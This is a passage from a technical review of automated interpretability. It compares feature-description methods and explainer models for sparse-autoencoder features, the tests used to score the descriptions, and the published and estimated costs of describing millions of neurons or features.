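| Adapter, about 528,000 parameters | 44.6% | 68.6% | 0.722 |

Each method had six attempts per feature. The adapters used six scales, and the labels' six attempts were either identical copies or the original and five paraphrases by a language model. Pepper and colleagues chose the best attempt in one round of scoring, then scored it again with new random texts. This second round removes the advantage of picking the luckiest of six scores. If half of the texts written from a label activate the feature, and each attempt is scored on ten texts, the best of six identical attempts would score about 70 percent on average by luck.

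The gap is wider on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with Goodfire's SAE features and automatic labels. The better adapter had a hit rate of 70 percent, against 50 percent for the labels. Some of these labels are nearly useless. For example, the feature for event-handling code shares the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others, and only 2 percent of the texts written from it activated the feature. An adapter's descriptions of the same feature were about event-handling code at all three scales and scored between 98 and 100 percent. Pepper and colleagues say they picked this example for its clarity.

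### How a student can beat its teacher

A model trained to reproduce labels can end up with better descriptions than the labels, for the same reason that a line fitted through scattered measurements can be closer to the truth than most of the points.

In a hypothetical group of 100 features with similar vectors, all respond to contrasts such as "rather than". The automatic pipeline labels 70 of them correctly and gives the other 30 various wrong labels. Nothing in the vectors indicates which labels are wrong. An explainer trained on these labels that can't memorise each case does best by making "contrasts" its most probable answer for the whole group. It then describes all 100 features correctly, although only 70 of the labels were right.

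This works only if the mistakes in the labels are random, because the explainer learns systematic mistakes too. It also fails if the explainer has enough capacity to store each label separately, as the 16.8-million-parameter adapter did.

The adapters' gains over the labels are less clear on detection than on hit rate. The best adapter for Llama Scope ties with the labels, at 0.722. Detection favors the labels because their explainer wrote them from texts that activate the feature, and the test uses more texts of that kind. The 70B adapters still beat the labels, with an F1 of up to 0.760 against 0.673, so the tie may be specific to the smaller model or to the Llama Scope labels.

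Paraphrasing also closes much of the gap in hit rates, although a paraphrase contains no new information about the feature. It accounts for about half of the adapter's lead on Llama Scope and on the 70B model, and for all of it on Gemma 2 9B, where the paraphrases score 39.1 percent and the best adapter scores 38.9 percent. Having six different wordings to choose from evidently helps a great deal, whatever their source.

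However, wording can't be the whole explanation. For 87 of the 3,243 Llama Scope features, no text written from the label or its paraphrases activated the feature, while text written from an adapter's description activated it ten times out of ten.

The two tests also often give high scores to different descriptions. For each feature, Pepper and colleagues selected one description for its hit rate on the generation test and another for its F1 on the detection test. For one feature of the 70B model, the description selected for F1 was "Syntactic formatting patterns in programming languages", with an F1 of 0.95 and a hit rate of zero. The one selected for hit rate was "SIMD instruction patterns in assembly code", with a hit rate of 100 percent and an F1 of 0.17. These are extreme cases, but they fit the tests' opposite biases.

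Pepper and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a user can pick the description that suits the purpose. But a database normally shows one label per feature, and a single description from the adapter would not reach both scores in its row of the table, whereas the automatic labels reached all of theirs with one text per feature.

An adapter can also describe a vector for which no exemplars exist, such as the activation on one token of one prompt. Llama correctly completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", without mentioning Plato. Pepper and colleagues took activations from 500 such prompts and had the model describe them. With an adapter trained on encyclopedia topics, the descriptions included the missing name at least once for 91 percent of the prompts, compared with 56 percent for SelfIE.

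This took about 6,400 descriptions per prompt, covering every layer, 20 token positions and ten attempts at each. Among prompts where both methods succeeded, only 4.3 percent of the adapter's descriptions contained the name. The information is evidently there, but someone who didn't already know the answer would have to find it among thousands of descriptions.

### Does a model explain itself best?

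Li and colleagues argue more broadly that models have "privileged access" to their own internals, so a model trained to explain itself will do better than another model trained on the same explanations. In their results, Llama-3.1-8B beats Qwen3-8B, and it beats the far larger Llama-3.1-70B unless the 70B model gets special preparation.

The paper's own table suggests a simpler reason. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with different weights, explains Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B does. The two models have the same architecture and similar training, and their activations on the same text are 97 percent similar by the paper's measure. The similarity between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B is close to zero. A vector from one Llama model therefore means nearly the same thing inside the other, while Qwen has to learn the correspondence from the labels.

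The 70B model's results support this reading. Its vectors have 8,192 numbers, so it needs a projection, a matrix that converts the 8B model's vectors to its own format. When the projection started from random values, the 70B model did worse than Qwen. Li and colleagues then tried first fitting the projection so that the two models' activations matched on ordinary text. With this change, the 70B model's simulation score for features was about the same as the 8B model's, but it still did much worse on whole activations.

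Gemma 2 9B is a clearer exception to the rule that a model describes its own features best. After training to describe the base model's features, the base model itself got a judge score of 43, its instruction-tuned variant got 57, and Llama-3.1-8B got 34. The variant's activations should be slightly less compatible with the features, but its ability to follow instructions apparently made up for that.

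Outside tests of natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic (2026) trained to describe whole activations, also suggest that a compatible format matters more than identity. Neuronpedia gave one of these autoencoders feature vectors from Gemma 3 27B and sometimes got reasonable descriptions, though it says the method still needs proper tests.

In an informal experiment on 45 features of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear map converted the vectors to Gemma's format and Gemma's autoencoder described them. The descriptions resembled those from Qwen's own autoencoder, with some drift. For example, a feature labelled "food and recipes" was described as being about preparing mushrooms. Another informal experiment built labels for 40 Gemma features from an autoencoder's descriptions of their exemplars. These labels did no better than ordinary ones, but both kinds scored close to chance, so the test could hardly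 have detected a difference.

Compatible vectors can't explain all of Li and colleagues' evidence, because one of their experiments uses only text. A model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer must predict what the model would answer without the hint. Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour exactly in 83 percent of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, did so in 58 percent. When Llama was the subject, Llama predicted more accurately than Qwen, with 64 percent against 57 percent.

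This comparison follows a test from *Looking Inward* (2024). If a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, the first model must be using something the records don't contain.

A 2026 experiment with the same two model families got the opposite result. It used data from CHIVE, a pipeline presented on Anthropic's alignment blog, which collects surprising behaviours and edits the prompts to find out what causes them. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether an edit would change Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted this as well as Qwen did, and Llama had no advantage over Qwen in predicting its own behaviour either.

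The researchers could not explain the conflict with Li and colleagues' hint experiment. It may be because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which a model can work out again by answering the question without the hint. A change in how often a model behaves a certain way over many long responses is much harder to reproduce internally, so both models may have to rely on general patterns in the training data.

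The CHIVE result weakens the case for interpreting the feature-description scores as self-knowledge. It doesn't contradict the scores themselves, because its task involves no inserted vectors. The evidence favours choosing an explainer model whose activations closely match the subject's, and on Gemma the instruction-tuned variant was a better choice than the subject model itself.

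## What does it cost to describe every neuron or feature?

Published costs range from less than 0.02 cents to about 13 cents per feature. Much of this variation comes from what the figures include. Some cover only writing a description, while others also cover scoring it, which can use 5 texts or 100. Transluce also wrote 25 candidates for every description it kept. The estimates exclude the cost of training an SAE and running the subject model to collect activations.

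### The $200,000 estimate

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It put the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000. *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (kh4dien, 2024), a version of the same post on the forum LessWrong, specifies that the $200,000 figure is also for Claude, so it is an estimate of what simulation would have cost with a 2024 model, not a record of what OpenAI spent.

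The post's token counts account for most of the $200,000 figure. The explainer takes in 963 tokens per feature and writes 30. Simulating the feature on five texts takes 24,075 input and 1,598 output tokens. At Claude's 2024 prices, writing explanations cost $3,400 per million features and simulation cost $96,000 per million, or about $149,000 in total for 1.5 million features. The published tables show no obvious source for the remaining quarter.

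The simulator produced 1,598 output tokens, so it must have written out its predictions. OpenAI's all-at-once simulation uses far fewer tokens but needs token probabilities, which Claude's interface doesn't provide. EleutherAI therefore compared its tests with the more expensive kind of simulation.

The $1,300 figure includes only one scoring request per feature, with five texts, so each feature can get only one of six scores, from zero to five correct. EleutherAI used 70 texts per feature in its own experiments.

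The difference between $200,000 and $1,300, a factor of about 150, also comes from two changes. The new method is about 24 times cheaper when both methods use Claude, and replacing Claude with Llama makes it another 6.5 times cheaper. With GPT-4o-mini, even the old method would have cost about $7,300, less than the new method with Claude.

### What OpenAI's run may have cost

Bills and colleagues gave no dollar figure when they announced their results. The nearest public evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's code through the company's commercial API in 2023. Describing 1,000 neurons with GPT-4 cost them $200, but this covered five different prompts per neuron. OpenAI's prompt made up 36 percent of the tokens, so its share was about $71. At that rate, describing all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL once would have cost about $22,000.

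Simulation with GPT-4 would have cost more. Lee and colleagues' bill works out to about $30 per million tokens, and Paulo and colleagues count 1,049 tokens for simulating one text all at once. Simulating ten texts per neuron, as OpenAI did, would therefore cost 31 cents per neuron, or $97,000 for the whole network.

Writing and scoring together would then have cost about $120,000, or 39 cents per neuron. This is a rough estimate. OpenAI used texts twice as long as those in Paulo and colleagues' count and also revised descriptions, which would both raise the total. But OpenAI ran its own model, so it didn't have to pay the list price.

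### Thorough scoring costs more than writing

In 2025, Paulo and colleagues published the most useful comparison of scoring costs. It assumes 100 texts per feature and gives dollar figures for 100,000 features.

| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
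| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring is even cheaper, at about $50. The $31,500 estimate for all-at-once simulation with Claude is hypothetical because Claude's interface doesn't return the probabilities.

When both run on Llama, fuzzing costs about a fifth as much as all-at-once simulation and a twenty-eighth as much as token-by-token simulation. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing fuzzing on Llama with simulation on Claude, because Claude is the better simulator. That comparison makes fuzzing look at least 47 times cheaper, but part of the difference comes from Claude's higher price.

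At these rates, fuzzing a million features costs about $6,800. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing a million descriptions costs $200, which seems too low. Each prompt contains 40 exemplars of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens. At the price the table implies for Llama, about $0.34 per million tokens, the exemplars alone would cost $435 per million descriptions. Adding the roughly 400 tokens of instructions in EleutherAI's 2024 prompt and a 30-token answer brings the total to about $580. At GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.15 per million tokens, the exemplars would cost $192, so the $200 may be based on that model's price.

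Even at $580, writing descriptions costs less than a tenth as much as fuzzing. Actual spending was split similarly in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which used EleutherAI's pipeline with GPT-4.1 on 540 features. The total was about $50, with $5 for writing and $45 for scoring.

Writing 50 million descriptions with GPT-4o-mini would cost roughly $10,000, while scoring them by fuzzing with Llama 70B would cost almost $340,000. This difference helps to explain why Neuronpedia has 50 million labels but apparently few scores.

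### Transluce's five cents per neuron

According to the totals Choi and colleagues published, their database cost $21,125 for 458,752 neurons, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Writing the descriptions took 50.8 billion input tokens and 595 million output tokens, which cost $15,951. Simulation took 2,891 GPU hours, which cost $5,174.

With two descriptions per neuron and 25 candidates for each, the pipeline wrote and scored 22.9 million candidates. Dividing the total costs by this number gives about $700 per million candidates written and $230 per million scored. Transluce didn't publish these two figures, but they are the ones to compare with the costs of pipelines that write a single description per feature.

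The next table gives the main estimates in dollars per million descriptions. Only the rows for EleutherAI's 2024 post contain published figures. The other rows are conversions, and Paulo and colleagues' row uses the corrected $580 for writing the descriptions.

| Source | Models | Writing | Scoring | Texts per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, OpenAI's prompt | GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 as simulator | $71,000 | $16,000 | not given |
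| EleutherAI, simulation | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 | $96,000 | 5 |
| EleutherAI, detection or fuzzing | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 | $2,540 | 5 |
| EleutherAI, detection or fuzzing | GPT-4o-mini | $160 | $125 | 5 |
| Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing | Llama 70B | $580 | $6,800 | 100 |
| Choi and colleagues, single candidate | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and 8B simulator | $700 | $230 | 25 |
| Choi and colleagues, best of 25 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and 8B simulator | $17,400 | $5,600 | 25 per candidate |

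Scoring costs more than writing in only two rows: simulation with Claude and fuzzing on 100 texts. With five texts, detection and fuzzing cost somewhat less than writing, and Lee and colleagues used a much cheaper model for simulation than for writing. Transluce's scoring was cheap because its simulator was small, but its writing was relatively expensive. The average prompt had about 2,200 tokens. The bill comes to $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, exactly twice the ordinary price of GPT-4o-mini, presumably because OpenAI charged more for fine-tuned models.

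Human labour would have cost far more than the $21,125 that Transluce spent. Its annotator needed 3.6 minutes per description, so all 917,504 descriptions would have taken about 55,000 hours, and the same sum would have paid only 38 cents an hour.

### Where the savings come from

For writing, nearly all of the saving comes from cheaper models. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for descriptions, measured the cost of OpenAI's list format with GPT-4o-mini and got $212 per million descriptions. Lee and colleagues' share for the same format with GPT-4 was $71,000, about 335 times as much. That factor has three parts:

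- **The general fall in prices.** GPT-4 cost about $30 per million input tokens in 2023, and its successor GPT-4o cost $2.50, a factor of 12.
- **A smaller model.** GPT-4o-mini costs about a seventeenth as much as GPT-4o.
- **Fewer tokens.** The prompt shrank from 2,338 tokens to 1,376, a factor of 1.7.

OpenAI's 2023 pipeline would have become 12 times cheaper even without any work by the open projects. Switching to a small model, by contrast, is a choice, and it saves money only if the descriptions remain good enough.

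The layout of the exemplars affects cost less than the choice of model does. In *Semantic Regexes*, a more compact format reduced the cost from $212 to $169 per million, or by 20 percent. Lee and colleagues' shortest prompt saved 62 percent, but changing the model has a much larger effect.

For scoring, the choice of method matters more. Fuzzing uses about 200 tokens per text, compared with 1,049 for all-at-once simulation. Most of the difference comes from the instructions and worked examples in the prompt, not from classification being an easier task. A simulation prompt repeats about 875 tokens of instructions and examples for every text, whereas a fuzzing prompt uses about 710 for five texts. The texts are also shorter in a fuzzing prompt because they don't need a tab and a placeholder for each token.

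Many services charge less for the part of a prompt that stays the same from one request to the next. Paulo and colleagues left this discount out of their table. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, all-at-once simulation would cost a little under four times as much as fuzzing, instead of more than five times as much.

Transluce reduced the cost of simulation much further by training a small model for it. This simulator scored 573 million texts at about $9 per million. Using Llama 70B costs $68 per million texts for fuzzing and $360 for all-at-once simulation. The simulator has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 70B and uses a much shorter prompt.

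The comparison isn't exact, since Transluce rented GPUs while the other figures use per-token prices, which include a provider's margin. Still, a fortyfold difference is too large for that to be the main cause. Training the simulator added little to the cost, because it took only a tiny fraction as many texts. This approach suits large projects best, since a team scoring only a few thousand features would spend more effort preparing the training data than it saved.

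Some researchers have used the lower prices to do more work per feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tests its description on the feature's real activations and revises it four times. This takes 13 requests and about 17,000 tokens per feature, and costs 34 times as much as a single attempt. With GPT-4o-mini, it still costs only $0.006 per feature, about a quarter of what Transluce paid for a description chosen from 25 candidates. With the most expensive models, it costs nearly $0.13 per feature, or about $125,000 for a million features.

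### An estimate for late 2026

Model prices fell sharply in 2026. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and cut both prices by 80 percent a month later. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions growing pressure from cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights. GPT-5.6 Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, has cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens since 22 September (Woolf, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, 2026).

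These price cuts matter less for neuron descriptions because the open pipelines already used very cheap models. GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so GPT-6 Luna's input price is only a third lower. The estimates below apply GPT-6 Luna's prices to the earlier token counts.

| Task | Earlier cost | With GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| One description for each of a million features, with EleutherAI's prompt | $580 | $180 |
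| Fuzzing scores for a million features, 100 texts each | $6,800 | $2,100 |
| Transluce's 22.9 million candidate descriptions | $15,951 | $5,400 |

If simulation still cost $5,174, Transluce's whole database would now cost about $10,600, or 2.3 cents per neuron. Most of the saving on candidate descriptions comes from not paying the surcharge for a fine-tuned model. At GPT-4o-mini's ordinary price, they would have cost about $8,000. The estimate therefore assumes that GPT-6 Luna, without fine-tuning, writes descriptions as good as those from Transluce's fine-tuned model.

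It also assumes short answers. Many current models can reason in writing before they answer, and users pay for those tokens too. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning for each candidate, the cost of Transluce's candidates would roughly double.

Other discounts could lower the total. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Luna at half price for batch requests, which suit neuron descriptions because they don't need an immediate answer. If the same discount applied to GPT-6 Luna, the candidates would cost about $2,700. Repeated input to GPT-6 Luna costs a tenth as much as new input, which would reduce the cost of fuzzing a million features from $2,100 to about $800 if the discount applies to instructions of only 710 tokens.

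A model with downloadable weights doesn't have to cost more. *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Xiaomi's model at $0.063 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens from the cheapest provider. Transluce's candidates would cost about $3,300 at that price and $7,300 at Xiaomi's own. A team can therefore pay little more, and possibly less, for an explainer that others can rerun later.

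Researchers often choose stronger models and spend more. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports a cost of $0.0235 per feature, with GPT-5.2 writing the descriptions and GPT-5 mini evaluating them. Evaluation takes 22,650 input tokens per feature, compared with 4,000 for writing the description. Transluce paid almost exactly the same price per finished description in 2024.

The paper saves money by describing fewer features. It studies a type of transcoder in which features are active about 4,200 times on a typical prompt to Llama-3.2-1B. Describing the feature behind each activation would cost up to $98 per prompt. The method estimates which activations matter most for the model's answer and keeps at most 100, so the descriptions cost no more than $2.35. This works well for explaining a particular answer, but a database that people can search by meaning still needs a description of every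 feature.

### Explainers that need no exemplars

Explainers that work from a feature's vector cost less to run because their prompts are short. A question and one inserted vector take up a few dozen tokens, while a prompt with exemplars usually has between 1,000 and 2,200. The explainer can also be an 8B model that the team runs on its own hardware.

The training data is cheap too. Li and colleagues got most of the final performance from about 32,000 labels, which would cost around $7 to write with GPT-4o-mini and OpenAI's list format. Labeling all of the roughly 4 million features in their training set would cost less than $900. The GPU time to train the explainer is an additional cost.

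But these explainers mainly reduce the cost of writing descriptions, which is already the cheaper step when a large model scores each description on 100 texts. Testing a description against the feature's behaviour takes as many texts as before, so scoring a million descriptions by fuzzing would still cost about $2,100 with GPT-6 Luna. A team that generated descriptions at six scales, as Pepper and colleagues did, and chose between them by fuzzing could even pay more overall, because each feature would need six scores.

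The saving is greater for rare features, because collecting their exemplars is slow. If a feature is active once in 10 million tokens, the subject model would have to process about 400 million tokens of text to provide 40 exemplars. A vector-based explainer can describe such a feature without any text, but the description can't be tested until someone finds enough examples to score it.

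## Does a larger explainer write better descriptions?

Writing costs fell mostly because of smaller, cheaper explainers, so it matters how much worse their descriptions are. In 2023, OpenAI found that the average score rose with the explainer's capability, though its announcement gives no figures. Atkinson and Feucht describe this improvement as slow. Scores fell sharply as the subject model grew, so a larger explainer alone may not make up for a larger subject model.

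Lee and colleagues scored descriptions by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the same simulator. On random neurons, GPT-4 scored higher when the prompt gave OpenAI's list of tokens and activations, but the two models were level when it gave plain text followed by a list of the active tokens.

Human ratings followed the same pattern. Five of the researchers rated descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. With OpenAI's format, GPT-3.5 averaged 3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 4.4, but with the simpler format the averages were 4.3 and 4.4. The simpler format therefore nearly closed the gap between the two models. On OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles, GPT-4's descriptions were still slightly closer to the correct answer than GPT-3.5's with either format.

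### Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Claude

Paulo and colleagues compared three explainers on a test set of more than 500 SAE features. The table gives the median score of each explainer's descriptions, followed by the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the scores. The simulation scores cover only 100 features. Random descriptions score about zero on simulation and about 0.5 on the other three tests.

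| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.64 (0.54–0.75) | 0.26 (0.23–0.30) |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.67 (0.57–0.80) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 (0.68–0.84) | 0.75 (0.65–0.85) | 0.70 (0.58–0.81) | 0.30 (0.28–0.32) |

The 8B and 70B models' score ranges overlap heavily on both fuzzing and detection. More than a quarter of the 8B model's descriptions score above the 70B model's median, so the explainer's size is a poor predictor of whether a particular description is good. The feature being described makes a much larger difference.

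But the ranges show how much the features differ, not how uncertain the medians are. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an interquartile range of 0.19 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.14. With 500 features, the standard error is then about 1.25 × 0.14 / √500, or 0.008, for each median and about 0.01 for the difference between two medians. The gap of 0.06 between the two Llama models in fuzzing is therefore too large to be chance, while the gap of 0.01 between Llama 70B and Claude could easily be.

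In July 2024, EleutherAI had reported a somewhat larger advantage for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finding open models "somewhat worse". That experiment used 350 features of GPT-2 and an older open model, Llama 3 70B. Paulo and colleagues also note that Claude might have done better with a prompt optimised for it, so their near tie doesn't show that the two models explain features equally well.

### The size of the scorer

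A smaller scorer gives lower scores to the same descriptions. When Llama 8B replaced Llama 70B as the scorer, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.70. A team that uses one small model for both roles therefore can't tell whether its low scores come from bad descriptions or a weak scorer.

The explainer comparison may also be unreliable. For fuzzing and detection, the medians and quartiles for Llama 8B as an explainer are identical to those for Llama 8B as a scorer. Two different experiments are unlikely to agree on all six numbers, so one set may be a copying error, or both may come from the same run. The embedding scores are better evidence that the explainer matters, because a separate embedding model calculates them. They were also worse for the 8B model's descriptions than for the 70B model's.

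A weak scorer also makes explainers look more alike. Suppose that a perfect reader would classify a share s of the texts correctly with a given description, and that the scorer's answer differs from the perfect reader's in a share e of cases. If these mistakes are random, then

measured score = s × (1 − e) + (1 − s) × e

With e = 0.1, descriptions that deserve scores of 0.90 and 0.80 get 0.82 and 0.74, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. With e = 0.3, it shrinks to 0.04.

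*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured how often smaller models agree with GPT-4o about whether a text fits a description. For texts that GPT-4o judged a clear fit, Llama 1B agreed 21 percent of the time, Llama 3B 70 percent, Llama 8B 86 percent and Llama 70B 93 percent. For texts that GPT-4o judged not to fit, agreement rose from 64 percent for the smallest model to 89 percent for the largest. Puri and colleagues conclude that models smaller than 8B are probably too weak for the best results. A small scorer may still be useful for ranking features, because EleutherAI found in 2024 that scores from models of different sizes correlate.

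Some researchers now use different models to write and score each description. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each write descriptions and score the other's, which prevents bias towards a model's own wording. This doesn't show which model is the better explainer, because the scorer changes along with the explainer. Comparing explainers would require at least two with the same scorer.

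Puri and colleagues did this with six explainers and GPT-4o mini as the scorer. They used four measures:

- **Clarity** tests whether texts written from the description activate the feature more strongly than random texts do. It equals |2 × AUC − 1|, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.
- **Responsiveness** applies the same formula to natural texts, which the scorer has sorted by whether they fit the description.
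- **Purity** is the average precision on those natural texts. It falls when texts that don't fit the description also activate the feature strongly.
- **Faithfulness** tests whether changing the feature's activation makes the subject model write more about the described concept. A score of 0 means no increase.

| Explainer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
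| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Scores improve most from 1B to 3B, partly because the 1B model often failed to answer in the required format. From 3B to 70B, a 23-fold increase in size, clarity rises by only 0.03 and purity by 0.09. Faithfulness, which the table leaves out, is low for every explainer, from 0.10 for the 1B model to 0.19 for Llama 70B. GPT-4o mini matches or beats Llama 70B on all three measures in the table, but it scored its own descriptions, which may have helped it. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either of its models, so the last two rows show an effect of capability, not necessarily of size.

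### Exemplars, activation values and reasoning

Paulo and colleagues also varied the prompt while keeping Llama 70B as both explainer and scorer. The next table compares how changing the prompt and changing the explainer affected the median scores.

| Change | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Llama 70B | 0.70 to 0.76 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Llama 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 to 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.75 |
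| 10 to 40 exemplars | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| 40 to 60 exemplars | 0.76 to 0.75 | 0.74 to 0.73 |
| Top exemplars only to exemplars of all strengths | 0.73 to 0.77 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Adding activation values | 0.75 to 0.76 | 0.73 to 0.74 |
| Adding written reasoning | 0.76 to 0.76 | 0.74 to 0.73 |

Increasing the number of exemplars from 10 to 40 improves descriptions at least half as much as increasing the explainer's size from 8B parameters to 70B. Giving the explainer activation values adds almost nothing. Having it write out its reasoning (chain of thought) doesn't help either, and takes much longer. EleutherAI also found in 2024 that extra information and reasoning led the model to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions. It suspected that this might be a limitation of the model it used, so a newer model could respond differently.

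The choice of exemplars can matter far more for a single feature than these medians imply. The explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer when given only the top exemplars, and that description got a fuzzing score of 0.80. When given exemplars of all activation strengths, it added that the feature is also active on "buff" and "Buffy", and the score rose to 0.95.

Another feature had the opposite problem. Its top exemplars were clearly about food, and the description based on them scored 0.89. The description based on exemplars drawn at random from all strengths was about prepositions, articles and possession, and scored only 0.57. A more capable explainer might have found the food pattern in the mixed exemplars, but no explainer can learn about "Buffy" from exemplars that don't contain it.

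Lee and colleagues introduced marking active tokens within the text, and both EleutherAI and Transluce cite them for it. EleutherAI's version, which adds the activation values, resembles one of Lee and colleagues' four prompts. With GPT-3.5, that prompt scored 0.109 on random neurons, compared with 0.125 for the simplest prompt. With GPT-4, the difference was negligible, so the extra numbers seem to hinder mainly weaker explainers.

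At Transluce, Choi and colleagues tested three prompt choices with GPT-4o-mini as the explainer:

- **Format.** Highlighted tokens beat pairs of tokens and activations both with the fine-tuned simulator, which had trained on descriptions from highlighted text, and with an ordinary prompted one.
- **Worked examples.** One example in the prompt was better than several.
- **Reasoning.** Asking for explicit reasoning steps lowered the scores.

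Choi and colleagues suggest that additional examples and reasoning make the candidate descriptions more alike, which leaves less to choose from. But variety among candidates can't explain why one example was better even when the explainer wrote only a single candidate.

Puri and colleagues got the opposite result on the first two points. Token-activation pairs did slightly better than highlighting, both for neurons and for SAE features. More worked examples also helped. Clarity rose from 0.53 with none to 0.55 with one and 0.61 with twenty, and purity rose from 0.70 with none to 0.73 with twenty. Using twenty examples raised the scores as much as replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o.

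The results probably conflict because the tests differ. Transluce's simulation score depends mostly on texts with very high activations, while Puri and colleagues also test texts with lower activations and texts written from the description. Highlighting is therefore not always preferable, and its lower cost is a more reliable reason to use it than its effect on quality.

### Newer and fine-tuned explainers

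More recent explainers have a clearer advantage. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, with labels from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the paper's own explainer. For two layers of each subject model, the researchers had a language model write texts from each label and measured how often those texts activated the feature. The table gives the results in percent.

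| Subject model | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer tested | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer tested | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer tested | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer tested | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first layer tested | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
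| Gemma 2 27B, second layer tested | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

On the two smaller subject models, the stronger explainers raised the share by 60 to 90 percent. On Gemma 2 27B the gains were small, and GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4o mini in one layer. Some of the difference may come from the prompts, since Neuronpedia offers several methods and has changed them over time.

The explainer that He and colleagues fine-tuned has between 8 and 27 billion parameters, and it has the highest share in every row. Like the explainers that Li and colleagues trained, it receives the feature's vector instead of exemplars. They first trained it on Neuronpedia's default labels. The explainer then writes several descriptions of each new feature, a language model writes texts from each description, and the subject model processes the texts. The description whose texts produce the highest activation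 becomes the preferred answer, and one with a clearly lower activation becomes the rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. He and colleagues repeated this once with pairs from the improved explainer.

The fine-tuned model was rewarded in training for nearly the same thing that the test measures, which gives it an advantage in the comparison with GPT-5 and Claude. Its lead is narrower on a related test of whether the feature is more active on texts that fit the description than on texts that don't. On that test it led in five of the six layers, but by less than half a percentage point in two of them.

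Transluce's distilled 8B explainer, which outscored GPT-4o-mini, had a similar advantage on the simulation score. Puri and colleagues compared Transluce's published descriptions with ones they generated for the same neurons without fine-tuning. Their own descriptions scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to Transluce's training on descriptions selected by simulation score. However, their own prompts had an advantage on these measures because they had refined them with the help of *FADE*.

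A small model can outperform a much larger one on the measure it was trained for. When the task is specialised, size may not help at all. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned 70B explainer described an 8B model's features no better than an 8B explainer did. But a fine-tuned explainer also picks up the biases of the score used to train it, which a general model with a good prompt can avoid.

### Why do scores level off at 70B?

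The scorer is probably not the main reason Llama 70B and Claude nearly tied as explainers in EleutherAI's experiment. With Claude instead of Llama 70B scoring the same descriptions, the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76 and the median detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. The scorer matters more for simulation, where switching the scorer to Claude raised the median from 0.29 to 0.33, while switching the explainer to Claude raised it by only 0.01. Paulo and colleagues don't report scores for Claude's descriptions with Claude as the scorer, a test that might have revealed details that Llama missed.

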